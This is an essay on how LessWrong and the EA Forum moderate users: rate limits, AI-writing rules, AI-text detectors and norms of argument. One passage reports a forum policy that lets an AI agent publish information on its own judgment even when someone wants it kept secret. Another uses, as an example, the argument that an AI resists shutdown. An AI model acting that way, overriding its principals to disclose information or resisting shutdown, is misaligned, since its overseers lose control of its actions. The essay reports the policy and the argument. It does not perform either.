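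Habryka replied that effort didn't count. He judged people by how their comments affected the quality of discussion, and said many who were honestly trying still didn't suit the site. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving users individual feedback and found that it rarely helped, especially the second or third time, except with teenagers and people still learning English. He thought he owed new users relatively little, but owed established users an explanation and a chance to change his mind, and he admitted that the team had fallen short on this occasion. He tried to apply a higher standard before limiting people who disagreed with him, and asked users to complain if they saw moderators punishing opinions that someone had reached by sane reasoning. But newcomers would find it difficult to make that complaint if they weren't told why they had been limited.

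People also disagreed about how much a limit hurts. Habryka preferred limits to bans because a person allowed one comment every three days can still complain and, in his view, can still take part in discussion under their own posts. The user who had compiled the list found that many limited people never wrote the 20 comments they needed to push an old, unpopular one out of the count, so the limit worked like a ban. In 2023, Ruby had worried that some of the limits then in use were "80% of a ban" without feeling that way to moderators. Another user thought limits were worse than bans in one respect, because they quietly give some opinions more room than others, whereas everyone can see that a ban has removed somebody.

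### Complaints about the automatic limits

In the comments on *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a user who had been rate-limited sarcastically advised others not to reply to dumb comments on their posts, because the person they reply to can get them limited by strongly downvoting a few of their replies. Arnold agreed that this could happen. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even if readers like most of their comments, so the minimum number of downvoters has often been met before one opponent votes strongly.

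The team later changed the rule to count only people who downvoted comments with a negative score. This helps only with limits that require several downvoters. In the worked example, two people voting strongly could no longer trigger the hourly limit by themselves, but they could still trigger the limit of three comments a day, which has no minimum number of downvoters. One person could also trigger it. If a user's last 20 items total +10, a single strong downvote from someone with 25,000 karma reduces the total to 0. A moderator who told a complaining user that one downvote can't cause a rate limit was therefore wrong about the daily limit, at least as Arnold published it.

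The same user had made a technical claim that they considered plainly correct, and readers had downvoted it. Arnold looked at the user's recent comments and thought the system probably shouldn't have limited them. He had no solution to the general problem, which is that few readers can check a technical argument and some people who make technical-sounding arguments are cranks. He thought cranks drive away people doing real work, and he was willing to accept some mistakes to keep them from taking over, though he thought it was reasonable to say that even one mistake was too many. Safety research is full of claims that only a few readers can check, so the system can limit users for making the corrections that researchers would most want to hear.

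Users also pointed out that people could game the system. A limited user can post harmless comments that nobody votes on until the unpopular ones drop out of the last 20. Arnold had noticed this but decided to wait until someone did it, and warned that moderators could impose harsher limits by hand. Another user had privately told a few people about being limited, and somebody then upvoted years of that user's old posts. Arnold said this might count as voter fraud. Users could ask people to look at a few comments and upvote any they thought were good, Arnold said, but not to go systematically through the archive.

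For people who rarely comment, the last 20 comments can go back months. One such user found it absurd to get a limit meant to slow down a heated exchange. But someone who writes enough decent comments gets full privileges back, and one user preferred this to forums that keep a permanent record of warnings, where almost everyone who posts for long enough is eventually banned.

The complaints seem strongest where they concern dissent. Arnold insisted that good criticism of LessWrong's consensus usually gets a lot of upvotes, and that people who blame their downvotes on disagreement have mostly argued poorly or repeated old points. But he also wrote that low-quality posts usually get a few upvotes if they agree with the consensus and a few downvotes if they disagree. If that is right, a mediocre critic of the consensus will be limited to one comment a day, while an equally mediocre writer who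 agrees with it can keep posting and perhaps improve.

One commenter doubted that the rate limits solved a real problem and hadn't noticed LessWrong being overrun with prolific but mediocre writers. Arnold defended the limits mainly because they saved work. Moderators spent about 20 minutes a day reviewing new and downvoted users, and he found it emotionally exhausting to decide each time where to draw the line. One moderator believed that the limits affected very few people, but wasn't sure, and granted that even a rare penalty could discourage others from writing. A long-time user who had been limited over a single comment still supported the system, because even good commenters sometimes get stuck in long, useless exchanges that make a whole thread hard to follow.

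### The EA Forum's version

The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits in August 2025, replacing a couple of its own. Its moderators had seen more new users posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated text. They expected to adjust the thresholds later and planned to track how often people hit the limits.

One user worried that a committed group could use the rate limits to silence people with unpopular views, and proposed several changes. Under these changes, the software would not treat someone as a burden on the Forum until about two-thirds of the votes on their writing were negative, across several posts or comments. Users with little karma could appeal quickly to a moderator who doesn't assume the software was right. For users with more karma, the software would only alert a moderator. The user argued that established users are unlikely to suddenly start posting AI-generated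 junk, so if the software flags one, it is more likely reacting to an unpopular opinion.

The writer in the worked example would do much better under these rules. If one reader gave each of the eighteen good comments its +2, and two readers voted down each of the bad ones, only four of 22 votes would be negative, or about 18%, far below two-thirds. The moderators said they would consider the suggestions when they reviewed the limits with more data, and went ahead with LessWrong's rules in the meantime.

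Limits on how often a person posts may not do much to reduce junk on the EA Forum. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a user described a list of 15 to 20 posts a day, most of them apparently by brand-new accounts. A limit of two posts a week doesn't affect an account that publishes once and never returns. The user wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but had found that a long, complicated post by a new user was usually AI-generated and a waste of time. LessWrong reviews first submissions and removes such posts before readers learn to skip everything from unfamiliar names.

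### Does turning newcomers away hurt a site?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia, a different kind of site. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues traced Wikipedia's years-long loss of active editors to a sharp fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. Wikipedia had introduced stricter quality control to cope with rapid growth, and the researchers concluded that the rejection of newcomers' edits, often with automated tools, was a main reason good newcomers left. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated what they could of the analysis on hundreds of smaller wikis and got similar results.

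Like Wikipedia, LessWrong tightened its rules in response to a surge and then automated part of the work. But a forum can do well with a few hundred good writers, while an encyclopedia needs many more people to maintain its articles. LessWrong also gives rejected newcomers a reason and lets them submit something else. The Wikipedia findings are a reason to check whether good newcomers leave LessWrong after a rejection, though the findings can't show that this happens.

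Before introducing the limits, Arnold's team looked at the early comments of people who later became good users and found that readers had downvoted some of them in their first few attempts. Arnold expected people like this to see that the site had standards and try to meet them, perhaps a day later than they would have otherwise. In 2024, one user described a roughly similar experience to somebody who had just received a limit. Other members had downvoted this user heavily in 2009 and recommended a close reading of the Sequences. The user did the reading and was glad of it, despite becoming a little less kind to people who were very different. This account comes from someone who stayed, and anyone who left after the same treatment wasn't there to reply.

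## May users post text written by AI?

A flood of AI-written submissions led LessWrong and the EA Forum to tighten their checks on newcomers, and it also raised the question of how regular users may use AI. LessWrong requires authors to keep text written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, separate from their own. The EA Forum lets authors mix the two and labels the result. Both sites now rely on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text.

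### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong's March 2025 rule, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, let people use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, spent at least one minute on every 50 words, and avoided the stock style of an AI assistant. They could also paste raw AI text into a collapsible section if they labelled it and the post made sense without it. The policy was close to one that the writer Gwern had suggested for LessWrong in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, under which a human must improve AI text before posting it.

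Moderators couldn't see how many minutes someone had spent on a post, but they could recognize the style of most AI text. The team later admitted that the rule had amounted to a ban, which it enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

The replacement came in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. It defines "LLM output" as any of the following:

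- text that a model wrote by itself
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited

All LLM output has to go into either an LLM content block, which has a header naming the model and a different typeface, or a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Text that a model has only lightly edited doesn't count as LLM output, and neither does code or a person's own write-up of facts and arguments that they found with a model's help.

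The rule's footnote on "substantially" reads "We'll know it when we see it." Habryka wrote more specifically in the comments that a model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but may not rewrite several in a row or add paragraphs. Another user asked about the warning that "borrowing language" from a model turns a text into LLM output. A moderator replied that this meant copying whole phrases, such as the headings that chatbots tend to write, and that picking up a useful term in conversation with a model was fine.

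A detector scores each post, and the site automatically rejects those above a threshold. Automatic rejection used to apply only to newcomers, but it now applies to established users too, and the team said it would lower the threshold. The detector skips text inside the blocks, but moderators will probably still reject a newcomer's first post if it is mostly AI text, and a note on the 2025 policy says first-time writers may not use any.

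One part of the 2025 policy, on AI agents (programs that act on their own), is still in force. An agent needs a human partner who puts real work into the post and vouches for it. But an agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has concluded, after thinking it through, that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This holds even if somebody wants the information kept secret. The exception is meant above all for a very capable AI whose existence the public doesn't know about.

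### Why it matters who wrote a sentence

The team took much of its reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. Readers mostly want to engage with the thinking that produced someone's words. According to the essay, LLM text had no such thinking behind it as of 2025, so nobody should share it as if a person had written it. A natural objection is that a text can be judged by itself, because identical paragraphs give readers the same thing however they were written.

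The LessWrong team answers that reply without taking a position on whether models think. For its purposes, it is enough that the author didn't write the text. Plagiarism steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident at all. Editing by a model carries the same risk, because models add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning. Authors often miss these changes because the smooth style makes the text easy to skim.

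The exemptions fit this argument. An author who has accepted a few corrections can still answer for every sentence. Someone who used a model to look up a fact and then wrote about it had to decide what to say. Code doesn't usually express anyone's beliefs.

But an author can sincerely believe something false that a model told them. One commenter cared much more about whether an LLM had done the research than about who had written the text. The example was a post about solar storms whose author had used LLMs for research, and which LessWrong's moderators had picked out as especially worth reading. A moderator at first thought people had talked themselves into believing it had major errors. After learning that an expert had said most of its plasma physics was wrong, the moderator conceded that it contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought that the main thesis held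 up and that objections to the LLM research missed the point. A rule about testimony doesn't help with this kind of mistake, so readers still have to catch it themselves.

One moderator wanted stricter rules for a different reason. This moderator worried less about false statements beginning with "I" than about the implied promise that each sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. The moderator thought that more than three quarters of LessWrong's users were making a mistake if they relied heavily on LLMs for their writing. The exceptions were people who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with over 100 karma. The moderator also wanted the blocks to look like quotations, so that someone skimming wouldn't mistake them for the author's words. Readers had already upvoted some obviously AI-written posts to about 20 karma, which suggests that voting alone doesn't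 filter them out.

### The EA Forum's labels

The EA Forum's moderators considered a ban and decided against it. Tremlett and Francis (2026) wrote in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that some authors find LLMs very helpful for getting ideas across and that some readers don't mind the results. The moderators also didn't want to leave everything to votes, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained at most a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers found this out only after spending time on them.

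From May 7, 2026, authors therefore had to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Users immediately complained about the placement. Austin said the first line of an essay should draw readers in, and found the notices tedious when they only mentioned copy editing. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought a warning at the top implied that AI help was bad, so some authors would avoid it even when it would have improved their posts. Tremlett replied that slightly discouraging the use of AI for final drafts was part of the intention.

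The disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Careful people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, wrote notices they didn't need, while people who posted low-effort generated text declared that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The notices were therefore a poor guide to the posts they introduced.

Since July 3, authors no longer have to disclose AI use. The Forum runs every post through Pangram, a commercial detector that the moderators had already been using to check disclosures and had found remarkably accurate. Depending on the score, a post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled. Authors can save a draft and see within seconds which label it would get. Anyone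 who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Comments and quick takes, the Forum's short informal posts, don't get labels.

A label doesn't take a post off the frontpage, but moderators move low-quality posts to personal blog, and they consider fully AI-written posts overwhelmingly likely to be low quality. They are also thinking about letting readers filter out AI-assisted posts, in which case a wrong label would directly lose an author readers. The Forum's policy lists no revision after July 3, and LessWrong still describes its March 2026 rule as its latest.

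### How reliable are the detectors?

In spring 2025, one LessWrong moderator thought the team was still good at spotting AI text but expected it to lose that ability within months. The best detection software has kept up better than the moderator expected the team to, though its accuracy depends on what is being tested.

Detectors of AI-written text got a bad reputation early on. Earlier detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Some detectors flagged almost none of the manuscripts as AI-written, and others flagged nearly all of them.

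Pangram, which was not among those 13, does far better on purely human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several leading detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. According to a summary in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), only Pangram could keep false alarms to one in 200 or fewer without losing accuracy. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a newer version flagged none of 9,687 human documents. One of that paper's authors works at Pangram, but Nakajima and Mizuno's independent result is nearly as good. At a rate of one in 5,000, a forum with 500 wholly human posts a month would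 wrongly flag about one every ten months.

AI detectors do make mistakes. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer reported that Pangram had marked part of an old post as 100 percent AI with high confidence, although deBoer never uses an LLM to write or edit. Forum moderators could get a second opinion from a general-purpose model. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest of these now match Pangram and can explain their verdicts, in one case for about three cents a document.

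Pangram is less dependable at catching AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models condense abstracts into key points and then rewrite the abstracts from those points. Pangram labelled 6.5 percent of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. Software made to disguise AI text also gets most of it past detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno tested a version that Pangram retired in September 2026, so their results may understate what it can do now. Desai and colleagues found that the newer version catches about 97 percent of fully AI-written documents. Still, a missing label on the EA Forum is only modest evidence that a person wrote the post. If the Forum uses Pangram's default model, a post could also get a different label after an update with no change in policy.

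Most disputes on the forums concern text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs improve their grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the content. Two AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labeled 3.1 percent and 3.4 percent of the polished reviews fully AI-written. Pangram flagged none of the originals, though some may have been in its training data. The reviews averaged about 350 words, so Pangram's rate shouldn't be applied directly to a long post, which Pangram judges in several pieces.

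The rate rises steeply when a model rewrites more of the text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 percent of those from 2023–25, but none of the 2013–15 originals. Karr and colleagues see this as a danger to people who use AI honestly. But their prompt allowed much more than grammar correction. LessWrong would count many of the rewrites as LLM output, so these flags would mostly be correct there.

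The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label is probably its least reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT. Pangram rarely called these essays AI-written, but its false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label. There is also no agreement on how much editing makes a text AI-written. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used treats a text as AI prose after edits to about 2 percent of its words, while Pangram ignores editing below a threshold.

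### One essay under both systems

Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, asked LessWrong's moderators about an ordinary use of AI in writing. Nanda dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of past writing and instructions to preserve the author's voice, and then edits the result by hand. The finished essay is text that a model wrote and a person edited, so on a literal reading of the policy, all of it belongs in an LLM content block.

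Habryka said the policy didn't apply to transcribing a dictated essay, because it was written without transcription in mind. He said the essay could be posted as normal text if the later editing was light, even if Gemini had suggested moving a section. Another moderator looked at four popular posts that Nanda had written with substantial LLM help and said the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them. Nanda suggested changing the rule's wording to "written or dictated by a human". Habryka thought this was reasonable, but the published definition still doesn't mention dictation.

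If the same essay got a high score because Gemini smoothed the phrasing more than its author noticed, LessWrong would reject it automatically. The author could put the whole essay in a block, or ask the moderators for permission before publishing to leave the block out. One moderator offered the second option to people who had used heavy AI editing but stood behind every sentence, and admitted that it was a bit of a pain for them.

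In May, the EA Forum would have required a notice at the top of the essay. Since July, the author can save it as a draft and see the detector's label. If the label is "Partly AI-written", the author can revise the essay, accept the label or dispute it, and people can read the essay in the meantime. A detector error therefore does more damage on LessWrong, where it can keep a post from appearing, though the author may be able to get it corrected quickly.

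A newcomer with the same habits would have a harder time. One moderator said they "certainly" didn't trust the many new users who promise in their posts that they stand behind every word. Nanda's posts already had a large audience, and moderators could look at them before answering. Someone whose first submission is a dictated critique of a well-known argument has no earlier posts for them to check.

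### Objections

Nanda's main complaint was that the policy treats many kinds of AI assistance alike. An essay that took days of human work could end up in the same kind of block as one that took a single prompt, and Nanda expected readers to see a block as a sign of low quality. If the rule had covered Nanda's own posts, Nanda would have broken it or published them elsewhere. Nanda proposed a tag showing how much an LLM had contributed. A moderator replied that readers can't tell from "50% AI written" which statements are testimony. LessWrong posts are full of remarks such as "I was surprised by X", and readers need to know whether anyone really was surprised. Moderators also doubted that authors could judge whether an edited text still said what they meant, because even users with high karma were often wrong about this.

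Habryka had tried to make the blocks unobtrusive so that people would use them, and meant them to show that including AI text was fine. Many readers found them too subtle and missed where the AI text ended. One user, who would have preferred to ban most AI-assisted writing, joked that the blocks were good because they showed whom to ignore. If many readers feel this way, authors who follow the rules will lose readers to those who don't, which gives authors a reason not to use the blocks.

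On the EA Forum, Brad West thought both sites' policies focused on the wrong stage of the work. Someone can adopt a model's faulty reasoning and retype it in their own words without either forum's software flagging it, while someone who checks every step and goes through ten drafts with a model can get a label. Nick Laing accepted this, but wants to talk to people on the Forum without an AI in between, and trusts karma to deal with bad research. Which of them has the stronger case depends on whether the forums exist to find good arguments or for people to talk to each other.

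People who write in a second language have more at stake. The EA Forum recommends that they ask an LLM to point out grammatical problems and fix these themselves, but also lets them have it redraft the whole post. One user there, David T, would rather read an author's own thoughts with a few errors than a polished version that says something slightly different. Under LessWrong's 2025 policy, a user who relied on Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak" noted that, in the same thread, a comment written with its help had 13 upvotes and an unaided one had 1. Two comments prove little, but they show why someone might want the help. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero also mislabelled LLM-translated reviews about as often as polished ones, while Grammarly-style corrections didn't cause the problem. Under either policy, correcting grammar is much safer than translating a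 whole essay.

The most consequential objection concerns research that AI does mostly by itself. Shortly before the 2026 rule, a user argued that nobody would spend weeks guiding an AI agent through alignment research if the resulting post would sit in the same kind of block as careless AI text. Such a person would have to both produce good work and persuade people to read it despite the label, and the people best at producing it might not be the insiders whom readers already trust. The user suggested letting authors spend karma to avoid the stigma, or giving them a special trust rating that they would lose if they repeatedly posted junk.

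A moderator replied that the policy allows any amount of AI research as long as a person writes it up, and guessed that LLMs had done much of the work for one respected researcher's latest post. The moderator didn't think models could yet do alignment research on their own, and expected that when they could, the results would come first from the AI companies. Models have improved a great deal since early 2026, so the claim that they can't do this research alone is less convincing now. The expectation that companies will get results first doesn't help outsiders. A company's researchers can find readers through their reputation, but an unknown person whose AI agent has found a flaw in a company's safety argument will have to explain it in their own words or hope that people read the block of AI-written text.

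## What do the rules say about tone and charity?

Users whose posts pass the newcomer checks and AI detectors must still argue in a way the forum accepts. The EA Forum has written rules about how to argue, and its moderators ban people who break them. LessWrong relies more on custom, and its users disagree about whether such customs help people reach the truth or only keep the conversation pleasant.

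### What the EA Forum enforces

According to the guide to norms that Lizka Vaintrob began, good writing on the Forum is kind, relevant and honest. The moderators enforce some norms and offer others as advice.

The enforced norms require users to stay civil, avoid sneering and generally assume that others are arguing in good faith. Users may not mislead readers, post spam or clickbait, promote hatred of a group, or deliberately misgender anyone. Moderators may delete needlessly rude content and warn or ban its author, and they enforce the norms more firmly on sensitive topics. They expect people to disagree about substance. They count threats, abuse and following someone around the site as harassment, but not criticism or merely being annoying.

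The softer norms are mostly writing tips, such as approaching disagreement with curiosity, criticizing supportively and saying how certain you are. For example, the guide suggests replacing "we should fund X" with a prediction that funding X would lead to Y as long as Q doesn't happen. Writers don't need credentials, and the moderators would rather see a rough version of an idea than not see it.

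The line between the two sets isn't sharp, because the enforced part of the guide also encourages people to care more about seeing what is true than about winning, and to say what would change their minds. Moderators can identify a sneer more easily than an unwillingness to learn, which they can only guess at. The bans in the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* are for things people wrote or did. For example, a user called Dubious Altruist was banned for three months for another rude comment after a warning about repeated incivility.

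Another user, Eugenics-Adjacent, got a six-month ban for flamebait and trolling. The user's posts had mostly attacked perceived groupthink in effective altruism. Will Aldred, the moderator who announced the ban, admitted to thinking "I hope I'm not making the Forum more like an echo chamber", but argued that trolls overrun most internet spaces unless someone stops them. Aldred had reason to worry, since members of a community often find accusations of groupthink provocative.

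Moderators also discourage speculation about motives. When one thread turned to why people held their views, JP Addison advised everyone to keep to the arguments, because questions about motives immediately become personal. Addison gave no warnings and wouldn't say that motives are never relevant.

### Two lists for LessWrong

Ruby thinks written rules only approximate good discussion, so LessWrong's users were left to describe it themselves. In early 2023, two of them each wrote a list of what it involves. Neither list was official, though Ruby's guide for newcomers links to one.

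Duncan Sabien (2023), in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, first spent over a year trying to work out good norms from first principles. He dropped that draft, named thirteen people he considered unusually good communicators, including Yudkowsky, Habryka and Salamon, and wrote down what set their writing apart. The result was eleven guidelines, numbered from zero:

- 0: Expect good discussion to take effort.
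- 1 to 4: Don't say plainly false things. Separate what you observed from what you inferred, and say roughly how confident you are. Make claims that someone could show to be false, or admit that you haven't.
- 5 and 6: Aim for "convergence on truth" and act as if others are doing the same. Keep at least two explanations in mind.
- 7 and 8: Don't confuse what people said with what it seems to imply, and let them restate it.
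- 9 and 10: Don't exploit loose labels. Take the greatest care when describing what is going on in someone else's head.

Sabien illustrates this by rewriting sentences. "Keto works" becomes a report of what the writer ate, for how long, and the eight pounds they lost. "You're clearly here in bad faith" becomes a list of the statements that caused the suspicion and an offer to start again. People may break a guideline if they have a specific reason and are willing to discuss it, but anyone too tired to meet the standard should usually stay silent. Some people complain that they would then never say anything, and Sabien welcomes that result.

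Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), liked Sabien's list but thought it missed some basics. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (Bensinger, 2023) also covers honesty, stating one's confidence and considering alternative explanations. Bensinger adds that nobody should answer an argument with violence, threats or by exposing someone's identity. He also wants people to look for cruxes, beliefs that would change their mind about the topic if they turned out to be wrong.

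The lists differ most on manners. Sabien mainly tells people how to phrase claims and handle misunderstandings. Bensinger includes an element called Goodwill, under which people should reward good reasoning and prefer forgiveness to punishment and civility to incivility, except in spaces set aside for rougher argument. But he allows bans for people who keep making off-topic arguments, if whoever bans them is honest about it.

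### Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Under the principle of charity, readers should interpret an unclear argument in its most reasonable sense before criticizing it. Steelmanning, the opposite of attacking a straw man, means answering the strongest version of an argument, even if nobody has made that version. To pass an ideological Turing test, a person must state an opponent's view so well that its holders would accept the statement as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan named the test after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human.

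Suppose a newcomer writes that every intelligent creature wants to survive, so a very intelligent AI will too, and will fight anyone who tries to switch it off. A skeptic might make the obvious objection that animals want to survive because evolution weeded out the ones that didn't, and engineers don't have to give AI the same desire.

A charitable skeptic reads "every" as "nearly every" and doesn't assume the newcomer expects AI to feel fear. The objection still holds against this reading.

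A skeptic who steelmans drops the comparison with animals. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The objection about evolution doesn't apply to this argument, so the skeptic has to think harder. But the newcomer may never have had this argument in mind.

To try the ideological Turing test, the skeptic might write that every mind we know of has had a drive to survive, so anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to explain why. If the newcomer agrees that this is their view, the skeptic has passed. The skeptic can then answer the newcomer directly with the point about evolution, which supplies that explanation.

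In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Bensinger argued that people should organize most arguments around the ideological Turing test and cruxes. He objected to the word "charity" because it can mean either being friendly or getting someone's view right, and these can conflict when the accurate reading of a person is the less sensible one. An author can also dismiss an unwelcome reading as uncharitable without offering a better one. Bensinger conceded that the word's vagueness may let people drop a mistaken view without embarrassment, but he still wanted a new word. EA Forum moderators use the old one. In a pinned notice on a sensitive thread, for example, Toby Tremlett asked people to interpret each other's comments charitably.

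Bensinger considers steelmanning useful mainly for thinking up new arguments. He argues that replacing someone's mistaken belief with a better one makes it harder to notice the mistake or understand the person who made it. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says steelmanning is for when you have read a poor media account of an idea and a smart person might have a better version. Karnofsky complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled what he believed.

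Zack M. Davis (2024) argues the opposite in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis cares much more about what is true than about what someone else thinks, and compares steelmanning to programming, where people routinely improve a colleague's suggestion before accepting it. Davis argues that if critics first had to pass an ideological Turing test of Davis's views, fewer of them would point out Davis's mistakes. Davis still finds the test useful when someone keeps misrepresenting a view. One reviewer of the essay suggested steelmanning positions and using the Turing test on people, which seems sensible.

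Davis's approach is easier on outsiders. A critic may need days of reading to state a well-developed argument about AI risk as its supporters would. Regulars who know the literature can quickly improve a clumsy objection and answer the better version, though the critic may then complain, with some justification, that nobody answered the original.

### Is this reasoning or etiquette?

Davis had already objected to the lists themselves. In *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023), Davis compares them to a list of tips for "physicist motors". Every motor obeys the laws of physics, but many different designs can work. In the same way, the laws of probability explain why some arguments succeed, but many styles of discussion can use them, including the adversarial style of a courtroom. A debater arguing one side has a reason to find errors that friendly collaborators might let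 through.

Davis could connect the first eight of Bensinger's ten elements to principles of reasoning. For example, people who win arguments with tricks that work equally well for false claims will spread false beliefs. But Davis saw no similar reason to think that rough discussions reach wrong answers more often than kind ones, so Goodwill looked like a preference about manners on a list of rules for thinking. A footnote to Goodwill mentions a rule of thumb that people should argue as if they were on their opponent's side. Davis replied that other communities call this concern trolling and dislike it because a pretend ally is worse than an open opponent.

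Davis (2023), in *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, criticizes Sabien's fifth guideline by comparing discussion to a prediction market. Suppose the market puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 85%. A trader who thinks it is 80% can spend 15 cents on a "No" share, which pays $1 if it doesn't rain and is therefore worth 20 cents to her. If she has enough money, she keeps buying until the market reaches 80%. If she is right, her trades have made the market more accurate, although she was trying to make money, not to agree with anyone. Davis thinks discussions work similarly, since a comment only helps if the discussion so far has missed something. Readers can judge the comment on its merits and ignore whether its author seems cooperative.

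In *On "aiming for convergence on truth"*, gjm (2023) defended Sabien, arguing that the trader does converge with the market, because the price moves toward her estimate. gjm also argued that people can be wrong while honestly looking for the truth. If gjm had a carefully checked proof that contradicted a result by the mathematician Terence Tao, gjm might conclude that Tao had made a mistake, but not that Tao wasn't trying to get it right.

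According to gjm, people who give up on convergence usually start trying to look good, which pushes their opponents to do the same. For example, two people might argue about theoretical physics in front of an audience that knows less than they do. If one calculates carefully and the other tells a confident story, the audience can follow only the story, and the careful person gets no credit for the work. Moderators worry about the same problem with technical claims that few LessWrong readers can check.

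gjm is probably right about what Sabien meant, since Sabien wrote that two people who disagree should both try to see more of the truth and not try to converge with each other. Davis has a stronger case about enforcement. A moderator who judges whether someone is cooperative has to interpret their attitude, and a lone critic of a popular view will tend to look less cooperative than its defenders. The disagreement soon became practical, when Sabien blocked a critic from a post about norms and moderators had to deal with a dispute between Sabien and Said Achmiz.

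### Who answers for what readers infer?

Many disputes over tone concern what an author left unsaid. *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* (Leong, 2018) takes up a distinction from the blogger John Nerst. Under decoupling norms, people may expect others to judge a claim by its truth alone. Under contextualizing norms, a responsible speaker considers how a claim will be received and addresses its likely implications. Leong's example is an invented finding that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the usual rate. A decoupler would let anyone state it as is, while a contextualizer would want at least a disclaimer, so that nobody uses it to stigmatize millions of innocent people.

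*Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (Rebecca Brown, 2022) introduces the distinction between decoupling and contextualizing with a 2020 tweet by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Dawkins wrote that people may deplore eugenics on moral grounds, but that it would work on humans as it does on cows and dogs. The tweet caused an outcry. Decouplers could read it as a claim about biology, while contextualizers could ask why a famous scientist had chosen to make that claim in public.

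Davis (2019), in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, thinks the distinction between decoupling and contextualizing is misleading, because everyone cares about context and people only disagree about which context is relevant. Davis relies on the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of implicature, or implied meaning. Grice observed that people expect each other to give as much relevant information as a conversation needs, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" implies that some are left. A host who tells a guest where the washing machine is, without mentioning that it is broken, misleads the guest with a true statement.

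Whether a speaker has implied something therefore depends on the conversation. Davis uses an earlier version of Leong's example, in which blue-eyed people commit murder at a high rate. An aunt who mentions this to her niece before the niece's third date with a blue-eyed man is frightening her over a tiny risk. A filmmaker who interviews murderers and has to explain why so many have blue eyes can hardly avoid mentioning it. Davis fears that contextualizing norms let people derail any discussion they dislike by demanding disclaimers.

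But Davis offers no general test of relevance, and philosophers haven't settled who decides what a remark implies, so moderators can't expect to find a simple rule either. In *Conversational implicature*, Kasmirli recasts Grice's theory as a set of norms and concludes that even this version can't establish norms of implicature that don't depend on the speaker.

Sabien's lists of norms put duties on both writers and readers. Under the seventh guideline, a reader who objects to what a statement implies should say that the inference is their own. In an older pledge, reprinted with the guidelines, Sabien promised not to blame people for reacting to what he said rather than what he meant.

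Suppose a critic points out that many people who study AI risk depend on funders who already take the risk seriously. The critic may only want readers to discount a survey of those researchers' opinions, but some researchers will hear an accusation that they are biased or dishonest. Under Sabien's guideline, they would say what they heard and ask whether the critic meant it. On the EA Forum, the critic may also be raising the questions about motives that Addison advised people to avoid. So criticism of incentives is harder to phrase acceptably than criticism of an argument's logic, even if it is just as relevant.

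Richard Ngo (2023), in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, describes LessWrong as strongly decoupling, so readers there treat a claim that one outcome is worse than another as only a comparison. In a policy debate, people may hear the same claim as support for causing the less bad outcome. For example, someone who thinks a war would be less bad than some other disaster may still hold that nobody should start one, and Ngo advises saying so explicitly.

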